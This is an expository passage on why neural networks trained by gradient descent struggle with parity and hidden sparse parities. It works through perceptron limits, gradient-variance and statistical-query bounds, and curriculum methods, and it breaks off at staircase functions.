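# Parity and Compositional Functions as Blind Spots of Trained Neural Networks

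## What parity is and what counts as a blind spot

A bit is a digit that is either 0 or 1. The parity function takes a string of bits and returns 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. For two bits, parity is the same as exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The parity of a longer string can be found by applying XOR to the first two bits, then to that result and the next bit, and so on to the end. Engineers have used parity for decades to catch transmission errors, since one wrong bit anywhere in a message changes its parity.

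A program can find the parity of 11000 by starting from 0, reading from the left, and switching between 0 and 1 at every 1. The running answer becomes 1 after the first digit, returns to 0 after the second, and stays there through the three zeros. The parity is therefore 0, meaning that the number of 1s is even. This method needs only a couple of lines of code and one bit of memory for a string of any length. Neural networks, which underlie almost all of today's AI, have had trouble with parity since the 1960s. In January 2026, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, then one of OpenAI's strongest language models, gave the wrong parity for 11000 when it had to reply with the answer alone.

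### One covered bit

If the last digit of the string is hidden and only 1100 shows, the parity equals the hidden digit, so the four visible digits do not narrow down the answer. The same is true whichever digit is hidden and however long the string is. Even with 999,999 bits visible out of a million, the best possible guess is right half of the time.

This holds as long as the covered bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bits are. If it were 1 only one time in ten, someone who assumed it was 0 would be right nine times in ten. Some known ways of making parity learnable depend on uneven data like this.

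Thornton (1995), in *Parity*, calls this property statistical neutrality and tabulates it for three bits. If any one bit is fixed at either value, the output is 1 in exactly half of the remaining cases. A method that looks for links between particular inputs and the output therefore finds none. Thornton also gives a neutral problem without bits, made of sixteen short statements such as "person consumes heat" (yes), "computer consumes heat" (no) and "computer dislikes heat" (yes). Each word appears equally often in "yes" and "no" statements. Perfect neutrality is rare outside such constructions, and Thornton concedes that rules about relations between inputs usually produce some accidental correlation between individual inputs and the output. For instance, when the output is the difference between two small numbers, a particular value of one number can make a particular output more likely.

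Unlike parity, majority vote can be partly predicted from a subset of its bits. Over five random bits, it returns 1 when at least three of them are 1. Someone who sees only one bit, a 1, can guess that the output is 1 and be right 11 times in 16. Four visible bits decide the result in 10 of their 16 possible arrangements, and the other six are ties that the fifth bit breaks. A standard measure of this difference is average sensitivity, the expected number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga explain in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that parity of n bits has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible value, while that of majority grows only like the square root of n. For five bits, the average sensitivity is 5 for parity and just under 2 for majority.

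Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, draw the same contrast between games. With part of a chess or Go position covered, you can usually still get some idea of who is winning, but in Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, covering a small part of the position can remove every clue.

### When the relevant bits are secret

In hidden parity, the answer is the parity of the bits in a secret subset of positions. The learner has to work out the rule from example strings and their answers. If the secret subset is the first, third and fourth positions, then 11000 gets the answer 1, because only the first of its two 1s counts. With 30 bits, there are about a billion possible subsets. In sparse parity, the subset contains only k of the n bits, where k is small. For example, there are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50.

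Guessing the wrong subset is the same problem as covering a bit. If the learner guesses "first and third", it has two of the three relevant positions right, but its answers match the true ones on exactly half of all strings, no better than a guess with no position right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a learner who scores guesses by their accuracy gets no feedback until the guess is exactly right.

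The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden subset. Each one is an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset quickly if all the answers are correct. Barak and colleagues estimate that sparse parity needs roughly k log n examples in principle, which is at most a couple of dozen for 3 bits out of 50. A lack of information in the data is therefore a poor explanation when a learning method fails on noiseless hidden parity.

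### Networks and how people train them

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result on. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass.

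Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The weights start at small random values. The training program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on some examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The transformer is the network design behind current language models. It processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention, and passes the result through a small network. The model uses the output at the last position to choose the next token. It therefore makes one forward pass for each token it writes, and each pass can use the tokens already written. In a chain of thought, the model writes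 intermediate steps first and uses them to produce its answer. For 11000, it could write the running parity 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and copy the last digit.

### Perceptrons and hidden layers

The first neural networks to attract wide attention were perceptrons, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. A perceptron adds up the weighted outputs of a set of detectors and answers 1 if the total passes a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked how many inputs a detector must read for a given task. They showed that detectors that read one input each are enough for majority, but that parity of n bits requires at least one detector that reads all n.

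A perceptron cannot compute parity if each of its detectors ignores at least one bit. A detector gives the same reading whether the bit it ignores is 0 or 1. Flipping that bit pairs every odd string with an even one, so the detector's readings have the same total over all odd strings as over all even strings. The same is true of any weighted sum of such detectors. To compute parity, the perceptron would need this sum to be above the threshold for every odd string and for no even string, so the two totals could not be equal. The lecture chapter *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* checks by computer that the totals are equal for detectors that look at two bits out of four. It also describes how readers took a theorem about single-layer perceptrons to apply to neural networks in general, which contributed to a long decline in funding.

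Minsky and Papert knew that a hidden layer removes the obstacle. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985) that hidden layers still lacked a learning rule as powerful as the one perceptrons already had. They proposed backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate the gradient through several layers. In hundreds of runs on XOR, training got stuck only twice, and they went on to parity of up to eight bits. With as many hidden units as inputs, the trained networks computed parity by a form of counting. In its simplest version, one unit turns on if at least one input is 1, another if at least two are, and so on, and the output adds these up with alternating signs. For 11000, two units turn on, and +1 − 1 gives 0.

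That addressed representation, but it addressed learning much less well, because researchers typically trained such networks on every possible string and so never tested them on a new one. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, trained networks on 15 of the 16 four-bit strings and tested them on the one left out. Networks with 3 to 80 hidden units that had mastered the 15 strings did worse than chance on the sixteenth.

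Removing a string from the training data tilts the remaining strings towards the opposite parity, which explains the direction of the error. Suppose the four-bit string 0000, whose parity is even, is left out. Of the seven remaining strings that start with 0, four are odd and three are even, so a leading 0 makes odd parity more likely. The same is true of a 0 in each of the other positions. When the network is tested on 0000, all four digits therefore favour the wrong answer.

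The 1998 commentary *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* argues that this result shows nothing about backpropagation in particular, since different learning algorithms will fail in different ways. The objection has some merit, because fifteen answers do not logically determine the sixteenth, and every learner has to rely on some bias to supply it. Still, anyone who uses a trained network relies on those biases, and here they consistently led to the wrong answer.

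### Four questions in one

Much of the disagreement about whether networks "can do" parity comes from running together questions that have different answers:

1. Does any setting of the weights make the network compute the function?
2. Does training find such a setting?
3. Does the rule that training finds hold on strings outside the training data, including longer ones?
4. Must the answer come out of a single forward pass?

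Most modern networks can represent parity. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) gives the shortest construction, a single unit that computes the cosine of π times the number of 1s, which is +1 for even counts and −1 for odd counts at any input length. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that one hidden layer of N ordinary ReLU units can compute the parity of N bits. Some very shallow designs cannot represent parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that two layers are the minimum for a transformer to compute it at every length.

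Training a network to compute parity is harder than building one that can represent it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, took a network wide enough to represent every hidden parity of its inputs and trained it on one picked at random. Accuracy fell as they added input bits, and at around 30 the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. They attribute this to the gradient being almost the same whichever subset of bits determines the parity. They add that the difficulty comes from the random choice of subset, and that a suitable network can solve the problem when the relevant bits are known in advance, as in the parity of the whole string. Networks can also learn small sparse parities, as Barak and colleagues showed by training many kinds of network on up to 4 relevant bits out of 30.

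Thornton's held-out string tests how a network handles unseen inputs, and longer inputs are a more severe test. The counting network that Rumelhart and colleagues describe has one hidden unit per input bit, so an eight-bit version cannot accept a ninth. A transformer accepts longer strings, but the procedure it has learned may work only at the lengths it trained on. Length generalisation means getting those longer strings right.

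Letting a network write out its steps can completely change how well it solves parity. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers that had learned to write a chain of thought solved parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits. When the experimenters erased the chain, accuracy dropped to between 49.3% and 50.9%. This does not show that a chain is necessary, because other models in the same study, trained on additional targets besides the final answer, answered without one and succeeded in 15 of 18 runs.

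Single-layer perceptrons therefore provably cannot compute parity when each detector misses at least one input bit, and gradient descent generally fails to learn a random hidden parity of 30 bits. But ordinary multi-layer networks can represent parity, and transformers that have learned to write out the running count can compute it.

### Blind spots, and lasting ones

A blind spot is a describable set of inputs on which a system does far worse than its general performance would suggest. Unrelated mistakes do not qualify, because nobody could predict where the next one will occur. A system that also fails at most other things does not have a blind spot for parity. Zhou and Riis use the phrase for game positions in which a program overlooks the best moves entirely, which fits the definition when the program is otherwise strong and the positions have a common description. GPT-5.2's wrong answer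 on 11000 suggests a blind spot, since Sato notes that the same model can write complex fluid dynamics simulations. Establishing one would require showing that the model fails across a class of strings.

A blind spot is lasting if it persists despite more data, larger networks and newer designs. A single-layer perceptron fails on XOR however many examples it is trained on, but adding one hidden layer solves the problem, so XOR was not a lasting blind spot. Hidden parity is a much better candidate, because the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applies to any network trained by gradient descent, whatever its size or architecture.

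Even there, a change in the training procedure can make a large difference. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a four-layer transformer that learned the parity of 16 bits out of 30. The model first trained with all the intermediate results written out. Half of the remaining results were then blanked out at each stage, until the model gave the answer directly with 100% accuracy. Preparing those intermediate results requires already knowing which bits matter.

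## Why gradients say almost nothing about a hidden parity

Gradient descent changes the weights according to the gradient, which lists how fast the average error changes as each weight increases. It can find a hidden parity only if the gradient differs noticeably from one possible subset of bits to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient is nearly the same for almost all subsets. Their proof starts from the fact that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings.

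### Different parities are uncorrelated

Suppose the target is +1 when the number of 1s in the secret subset is even and −1 when it is odd. With d input bits, there are 2^d possible subsets, each of which defines a different target. We can compare two targets by multiplying their values on each string and averaging the products over all strings. This average is 1 if the targets always agree, −1 if they never agree, and 0 if they agree on half of the strings.

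A bit that belongs to both subsets affects both answers in the same way, so it cancels in their product. If the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the product is the parity of bits 1 and 3. Each remaining bit contributes a factor of +1 when it is 0 and −1 when it is 1, which averages to zero if both values are equally likely. Since the bits are independent, the average of the product equals the product of these averages, so it is zero if at least one bit remains. This is always the case when the subsets are different. Functions whose product averages to zero are called orthogonal, by analogy with perpendicular directions.

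### The part of the gradient that depends on the target

Let p(x) be the network's output on string x and h(x) the right answer, and measure the error by ½(p(x) − h(x))². Let g_j(x) be the rate at which the output on x changes as weight j increases. The gradient for weight j is then the average over all strings of (p(x) − h(x)) · g_j(x), which splits into two pieces:

average of p(x) · g_j(x) − average of h(x) · g_j(x)

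The first piece is the same for every target. The second measures how strongly the target correlates with g_j, and g_j depends only on the network.

In ordinary space, the squares of an arrow's components along perpendicular directions add up to no more than the square of its length. Orthogonal functions obey the same rule. If you compute the second piece for all 2^d parities and add up the squares, the total is at most the average of g_j(x)². The mean square over the possible targets is therefore at most that average divided by 2^d. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem:

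variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2^d

G² is the sum of all the g_j(x)², averaged over strings, so G measures how sensitive the output is to the weights. The variance is the mean squared distance between the gradient for a random target and the average gradient over all targets. The proof makes no assumption about the network's layers or connections. A larger network may have a larger G, but each extra input bit halves the bound. The theorem also covers common classification losses, because their gradients split in the same way.

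The theorem allows exceptions. At weights that nearly compute one parity, the gradient may point clearly towards that parity if it is the target. But the gradient at those weights is about the same for nearly all other targets. Even if a network can represent every parity, the gradient at its starting weights may therefore give almost no indication of where the right weights are.

### Thirty bits

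With 30 bits there are 2^30 possible targets. The square root of 2^30 is 32,768, so the informative part of the gradient has a typical size of at most G/32,768.

A training program usually estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient from one example typically differs from the true average by something like G, and averaging b examples shrinks this sampling noise to about G/√b. Reducing the noise to G/32,768 takes about a billion examples per step, roughly the number of 30-bit strings. Rounding is a smaller problem at this length, since ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can resolve relative differences of about one part in 17 million.

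In the experiment that stalled at around 30 bits, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units per input bit. That gives 300 units for 30 bits, although 45 are enough to represent any parity of that length. They trained it with the hinge loss, which is zero when the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

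Gaussian elimination solves the same problem easily. Suppose there are three bits and the examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0, where the label 1 means odd and 0 means even. Adding the first and third examples, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 001 → 1, so the third bit is in the subset. Adding this result to the second example gives 010 → 0, so the second bit is not in the subset. Adding that result to the first example gives 100 → 1, so the first bit is in the subset.

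*Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) puts the number of random examples needed to identify a parity on d bits at about d plus a term that grows like log d. For 30 bits, 40 examples are enough with a probability above 99.9%. Gaussian elimination then takes about d² elementary steps per example, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), or some 36,000 steps in total. Elimination needs so few examples because it combines particular ones so that their bits cancel, whereas averaging over many examples hides the relations between them.

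### Whole training runs and statistical queries

The theorem describes the gradient at one setting of the weights, but small amounts of information about the parity might accumulate over thousands of training steps. An older theory addresses this possibility. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Michael Kearns (1998) studied learners that never see individual examples. In a statistical query, the learner chooses a function of the input and its answer, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data to within some tolerance τ. A query could return, for example, the average value of the first bit or the fraction of examples in which the first bit matches the answer.

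Each component of a gradient is an average of this kind, once the program caps its size at 1. Sampling noise and rounding errors correspond to the tolerance. A learner with statistical queries can therefore learn anything that training with noisy gradients can. Kearns proved that no such learner can find hidden parities efficiently. Avrim Blum and colleagues (1994) used Fourier analysis, which writes every function of bits as a weighted sum of parities, to characterise what statistical queries can learn.

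The limit again follows from orthogonality. Suppose the learner always receives the part of the answer that does not depend on the target. This reply is within the tolerance τ for every parity whose correlation with the query is at most τ. The squared correlations of all parities with the query add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 targets. For 60 bits there are about 10^18 targets, so the learner needs on the order of 10^14 queries.

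A network with a million weights uses a million queries at every step, so by this count it would still need about a hundred million steps for 60 bits. For 30 bits, the count is only about 107,000 queries, fewer than this network uses in its first step. The guarantee is therefore useful only for longer strings, and the evidence at 30 bits comes from the sampling calculation and the experiment.

### How well one target predicts another

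Abbe and Sandon extended the argument beyond parity with a measure called cross-predictability. It is the squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the same collection, averaged over many such pairs, where the correlation is the average product of their answers over the inputs. Cross-predictability is 1 if the collection always supplies the same target. For hidden parities it is 1/2^d, because two draws have a correlation of 1 if they are the same parity and 0 otherwise. For parities of 3 bits out of 50 it is 1/19,600. The informative part of the gradient can then be as large as G/140, which is one reason training can often find sparse parities.

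Abbe and Sandon suggest that ordinary tasks have much higher cross-predictability. The objects in a photograph are related to whether someone took it outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights will probably already have some correlation with that pixel's colour, and training can build on it.

However, high cross-predictability does not guarantee successful learning. For example, a collection might supply "always +1" a tenth of the time, "always −1" a tenth of the time, and a completely random function otherwise. Its cross-predictability is about 0.04, far above that of 30-bit parity, but no efficient method can learn the random functions, which make up four-fifths of its targets.

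In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon turned the measure into a lower bound on the error of a trained network:

error ≥ ½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4)

C is the cross-predictability, m is the number of examples in each batch, and σ is the amount of noise in the gradient. J is the total length of the steps that training would take if all the answers were chosen by fair coin flips. For 30-bit parity and unlimited batches, the last factor is about 1/181, so the bound guarantees an error close to one half only if J/σ is much smaller than 181. With batches of 10,000 the factor rises to about 1/10, and with a batch of one it exceeds 1, which usually makes the bound uninformative.

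### Random targets and fair bits

The hardness results assume that the target is a random parity. A designer who knows the subset can set the weights to compute it. But if the designer ignores the subset and starts from independent random weights, a fixed subset of 15 bits is exactly as hard to learn as a random subset of 15, because shuffling the input positions does not change the distribution of starting networks.

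This symmetry argument does not cover the parity of the whole string, because shuffling the positions leaves that parity unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn it, but other networks still fail. Abbe and Sandon drew 13 × 13 grids in which each square was black with probability one half, and asked whether the number of black squares was even or odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units fitted its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Those images provide 1,000 equations in 169 unknowns, far more than elimination needs to find the parity.

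The orthogonality calculation also depends on each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If every bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, its factor averages 0.8 instead of zero. The parities of two subsets that differ in one position then have a correlation of 0.8, and the parities of two that differ in 15 positions have a correlation of about 0.035. Neither correlation is zero, so the bound G²/2^d no longer applies. However, changing the input distribution does not remove the difficulty for every target. Ohad Shamir (2016) proved a similar result for periodic functions of smoothly distributed inputs.

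### Small batches and exact gradients

The remaining assumption is that each gradient contains some error. The formal results for whole training runs need this assumption because, in exact arithmetic, even a minute difference between two gradients could identify the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the error can be much smaller than the precision of a computer. Abbe and Sandon stress that errors in the gradients are different from errors in the answers. Noise of the size they add to gradients would be too small to matter in the answers, and elimination would still work.

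Without such an error, the conclusion can reverse. Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm when it uses one example per step. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended this to larger batches. Suppose each batch has b examples and the computer rounds each gradient component to a multiple of ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any efficient method that learns from examples. If bρ² is large enough, SGD can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can. The theorems don't cover the range between these two conditions.

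With ρ = 1/1,024, the first condition allows batches of up to 127 examples, while the second requires well over a million. With ρ at about 2^−23, roughly the resolution of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, the first condition allows batches of up to about a million. Much ordinary training therefore falls outside the range where theory rules out learning parity, although Abbe and colleagues note that people often train deep networks with only a few bits of precision.

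The proof works by recovering individual examples from averages. The fraction of a batch with some property is a whole number divided by the batch size b, so a sufficiently precise average gives the exact count. The procedure first counts how many examples in a batch begin with 0 and how many with 1, and chooses one of these openings at random in proportion to the counts. It then takes a new batch, counts how the examples with that opening continue, and extends the opening by another digit. Eventually only one example in a batch matches the opening. The counts for the remaining positions are then all 0 or 1, and they give the rest of the example and its answer. Once the procedure has collected enough examples, it can run Gaussian elimination on them.

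The fluctuations that the 30-bit calculation treated as noise therefore contain the data that elimination needs. Using them requires a very unusual network. Abbe and colleagues choose its structure and starting weights so that certain gradient components equal the required counts, and they build the whole learning algorithm into it as a circuit. Gradient descent only carries data into the circuit and stores intermediate results. The design also uses a piecewise-linear activation function with five pieces. ReLU units would work only if some of the weights stayed fixed during training. The starting weights do not depend on the secret subset, but the construction does supply the method for finding it.

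Ordinary training starts from random weights, and the proof gives no reason to expect a network trained this way to develop a procedure for extracting examples. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training fails, even with noise-free gradients, whenever the average squared correlation between a randomly initialized network and the target is small enough. Proving the conjecture would extend the theory to ordinary small-batch training. For now, the evidence that such training fails on long hidden parities is largely experimental.

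### When the answers contain errors

If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, the sum of 15 examples has the wrong parity about 48% of the time, so it is almost useless for Gaussian elimination. A computer can still solve the 30-bit problem by checking all of the roughly one billion subsets against a few hundred examples, but that search quickly becomes impractical for longer strings.

Elimination still works when errors are very rare. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) gives the condition for a related problem as an error rate somewhat below one over the number of bits. With 1,000 bits and one wrong answer in 100,000, for example, even a sum of 1,000 examples is right about 99% of the time.

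At higher error rates, the best-known method is by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. It sorts the examples into groups that agree on a block of bits, then adds pairs within each group to cancel the whole block at once. Each result combines fewer examples than in elimination, so it contains less noise, and the method pools a huge number of these results. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives both the running time and the number of examples needed as 2 to a power proportional to d/log d. A variant by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than d examples but takes longer, with an exponent proportional to d/log log d.

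Many researchers believe that no fast method exists for learning a parity from noisy answers. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that, for a fixed error rate below one half, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d, even a randomized one, can recover a random subset with constant probability. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), the conjecture extends to error rates as low as about 1/√d. Since no known algorithm efficiently learns a long parity from noisy answers, only a network's failure on the noiseless problem shows a weakness specific to gradient descent.

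### Flat regions without traps

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that parity can be hard to learn even when there are no bad local minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. A bad local minimum is a setting of the weights that is better than all nearby settings but worse than the best solution.

Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, in which each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it by multiplication and addition. Placing XOR at every node gives parity, so the hardness results apply to these networks too. Even so, they proved that every local minimum is a perfect solution, provided that the weights are the smallest that produce the network's current outputs. Without that condition there may be other local minima, but from any imperfect setting of the weights, some path leads to a lower error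 without the error ever increasing along the way. They checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

They instead found extremely flat saddle points, where the slope is zero but the error falls in some directions. In their parity example, every entry in the network equals one half, and the network gives odd and even equal weight on every string. Close to this point, moving a distance r lowers the error by at most a constant times r^(d/2 + 1), where d is the number of bits. For 32 bits the exponent is 17, so a move of 0.1 would lower the error by at most 10^−17 times that constant, if 0.1 is small enough for the bound to apply. Downhill paths from this point therefore start out almost flat.

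In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed their training failures to uninformative gradients, and wrote that local minima and large numbers of saddle points did not seem to be the cause. Their account is compatible with one based on saddles, since gradients carry little information near a very flat saddle. But the saddle result concerns the parity of all the bits in one special family of networks, and Furman and colleagues only suggest that such saddles are what slows training. Standard networks can also have bad local minima. The hardness theorems limit only how much the slope of the loss surface can vary from one hidden subset to another, so they do not determine the surface's shape.

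## When training does find a parity

The gradient theorem shows that hidden parity is hard to learn when there are very many possible targets and no two are correlated. Training can therefore succeed when only a few bits matter, or when the network can detect some of the relevant bits from the data before it has found the rest. With suitable starting weights, a network can also learn the parity of the whole string.

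### Few relevant bits

With 50 input bits, going from 3 relevant bits to 10 raises the number of possible subsets from 19,600 to about 10.3 billion. The limit on the typical size of the gradient's informative part drops from G/140 to about G/101,000. For a fixed number k of relevant bits among n, the number of subsets grows like n^k, and so does the number of statistical queries a learner needs if the replies contain a constant amount of noise.

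In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit, using strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits. The models they trained included ordinary networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, single units with a zigzag or sine-shaped activation function, small transformers, and "PolyNets", which multiply k weighted sums together. Every type learned each parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs at one or more of the four learning rates tried. Most needed only one example per step, but the transformers and the narrowest networks needed at least 16.

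For 4 relevant bits out of 30, there are 27,405 possible subsets and n^k is 810,000, so 100,000 steps is roughly comparable to the limit. The comparison is loose because each step calculates a gradient for every weight, which amounts to many queries. The number of steps also grew faster on larger problems than expected from the small ones.

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then jumped to 100%. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which suggests that training wasn't a blind search that eventually got lucky, since a blind search would sometimes succeed early. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time even when they used different examples.

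Training can succeed because the first gradient already differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. Write each bit as +1 if it is 0 and −1 if it is 1, so that the parity is the product of the k relevant bits. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, which is on when most of its inputs are +1. The gradient for a bit's weight depends on the average of the answer times that bit, counting only the strings on which the unit is on. Multiplying the answer by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The unit's on/off state is a majority vote, which usually correlates more strongly with the shorter parity. For example, with 2 relevant bits out of 5, the gradient is three times as large for the relevant bits as for the others.

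This difference shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2,500 examples when 3 of 50 bits are relevant and about 2 × 10^15 when 10 are.

A simplified PolyNet shows why accuracy can stay flat while the weights improve. Suppose the input has 300 bits in three groups of 100, with one relevant bit in each group. The network computes a weighted sum of each group, with all weights starting at 1, then multiplies the three sums. Barak and colleagues show that, for this kind of network, the gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, and the gradient for every irrelevant weight is zero. If the three relevant weights equal w, each grows at the rate w², reaching 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99. The 99 irrelevant bits in each group add noise with a typical size of 10 to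 the group's sum, so accuracy is about 50.2% at time 0.5, 66% at time 0.9 and almost 100% at time 0.99.

In their experiments, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while accuracy was still flat, and it followed a different course when they trained the network on noise.

Later work has asked whether training could take fewer than about n^(k−1) steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes this as the conjectured minimum for ordinary networks of bounded width and depth that see new examples at each step. Researchers have proved it under particular assumptions, such as noisy gradients averaged over all strings. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that extra width can make up for imprecise gradients. A single hidden unit is enough if the gradient is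 precise enough. A specially built network with k times as many hidden units as there are sets of k − 1 bits also reveals any k-bit parity in a single gradient, and the gradient error it tolerates does not shrink as n grows. For 50 bits, this network needs 3,675 units when k is 3 but about 25 billion when k is 10.

Experiments on longer strings therefore tend to use fewer relevant bits. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a faster variant of gradient descent, compares training methods on 2 relevant bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. Each problem has between about 80,000 and 230,000 possible subsets.

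### Uneven bits and easier examples

If bits are not equally likely to be 0 and 1, a parity correlates with its individual bits. Suppose the answer is the parity of two bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.1. When the first bit is 0, the answer is 1 only if the second bit is 1, which has probability 0.1. When the first bit is 1, the answer is 1 with probability 0.9. If a third bit is irrelevant, the answer is 1 with probability 0.18 whatever that bit's value. A learner can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time.

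Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, used a different kind of uneven data. Half of their examples are ordinary random strings. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. Each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Because the number of relevant bits is odd, the answer in this half equals their shared value. Over the whole data set, each relevant bit matches the answer 75% of the time and each irrelevant bit 50%. They proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer learns the parity from these data, as long as the number of relevant bits grows slowly enough with n. Methods that only adjust the weights on a fixed set of features would need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights to learn it.

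They also tested networks on the parity of the sum of three handwritten digits. A network with 512 hidden units reached almost 80% accuracy, while methods with fixed features barely beat chance. The theorem has limited practical use for finding a hidden parity, because whoever prepares the examples has to know which bits are relevant.

Making 1s rare early in training avoids this problem. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) trained a network with 100 hidden units on the parity of 20 bits out of 100. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose the 20 bits. With fair bits, which are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the network did no better than guessing after 25,000 epochs. They then tried a curriculum, in which easier examples come first. Each bit was 1 only one time in 40 until the network had learned these strings, and then they switched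 to fair bits. The network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs.

Strings in the first stage contain 0.5 relevant 1s on average, so when the answer is odd there is usually exactly one. If a given relevant bit is 1, the answer is odd 69% of the time, compared with 31% if it is 0. If each bit were 1 a tenth of the time, those percentages would be 50.7% and 49.3%, so a large parity needs strongly uneven bits. But the bits can also be too uneven. In a test with a parity of 10 bits, where each bit was 1 only one time in 1,000, about 99% of strings contained no relevant 1, and the network did not learn the parity within 100,000 steps.

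The second stage is necessary because the strings in the first contain 2.5 ones on average, while strings of fair bits contain about 50. Networks trained only on uneven bits reached zero training error but still made many mistakes on fair ones. In the two-stage runs, accuracy on fair strings stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and rose quickly after the switch. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that such a curriculum can learn any parity of an even number of bits with computation polynomial in both n and k, although the proof uses convenient starting weights and trains one layer at a time.

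For a curriculum to help, the easy examples have to follow the same rule as the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that return the parity of one subset when a string has few 1s and the parity of a separate subset otherwise. Early training on strings with few 1s then gives no information about the second subset. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, gradient descent with noisy gradients fails to learn some function of this kind.

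Their curriculum also assumes that someone can supply correct answers for strings with any chosen proportion of 1s. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi instead started from a fixed data set in which a small fraction of the strings had few 1s (*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, June 2023). They trained on those strings first and then on the whole set. Picking out the strings only requires counting 1s, which took less than a second for 10 million strings of 100 bits.

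They proved that this ordering can reduce the number of training steps to roughly n, when unordered training needs at least about n². The n² lower bound applies to parities of six or more bits, with noisy gradients and very large batches. Ignoring constant factors, for 100 bits it would assume about one easy string in 100 million and batches of around 10^16 examples. The experiments are therefore better evidence for practical training. In experiments with 1% easy strings, ordered training learned every size of parity they tried from 100,000 examples, while unordered training needed more examples as the number of relevant bits grew. When half of the strings were easy, the ordering made training slower. It also helped less with some other targets, such as the parity of five bits plus half the parity of six others, where it sped up learning of only the five-bit part.

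### Stepping stones in the target

The target itself can also reveal some of the relevant bits first. With bits written as +1 and −1, a staircase is a sum in which each term adds one more bit:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

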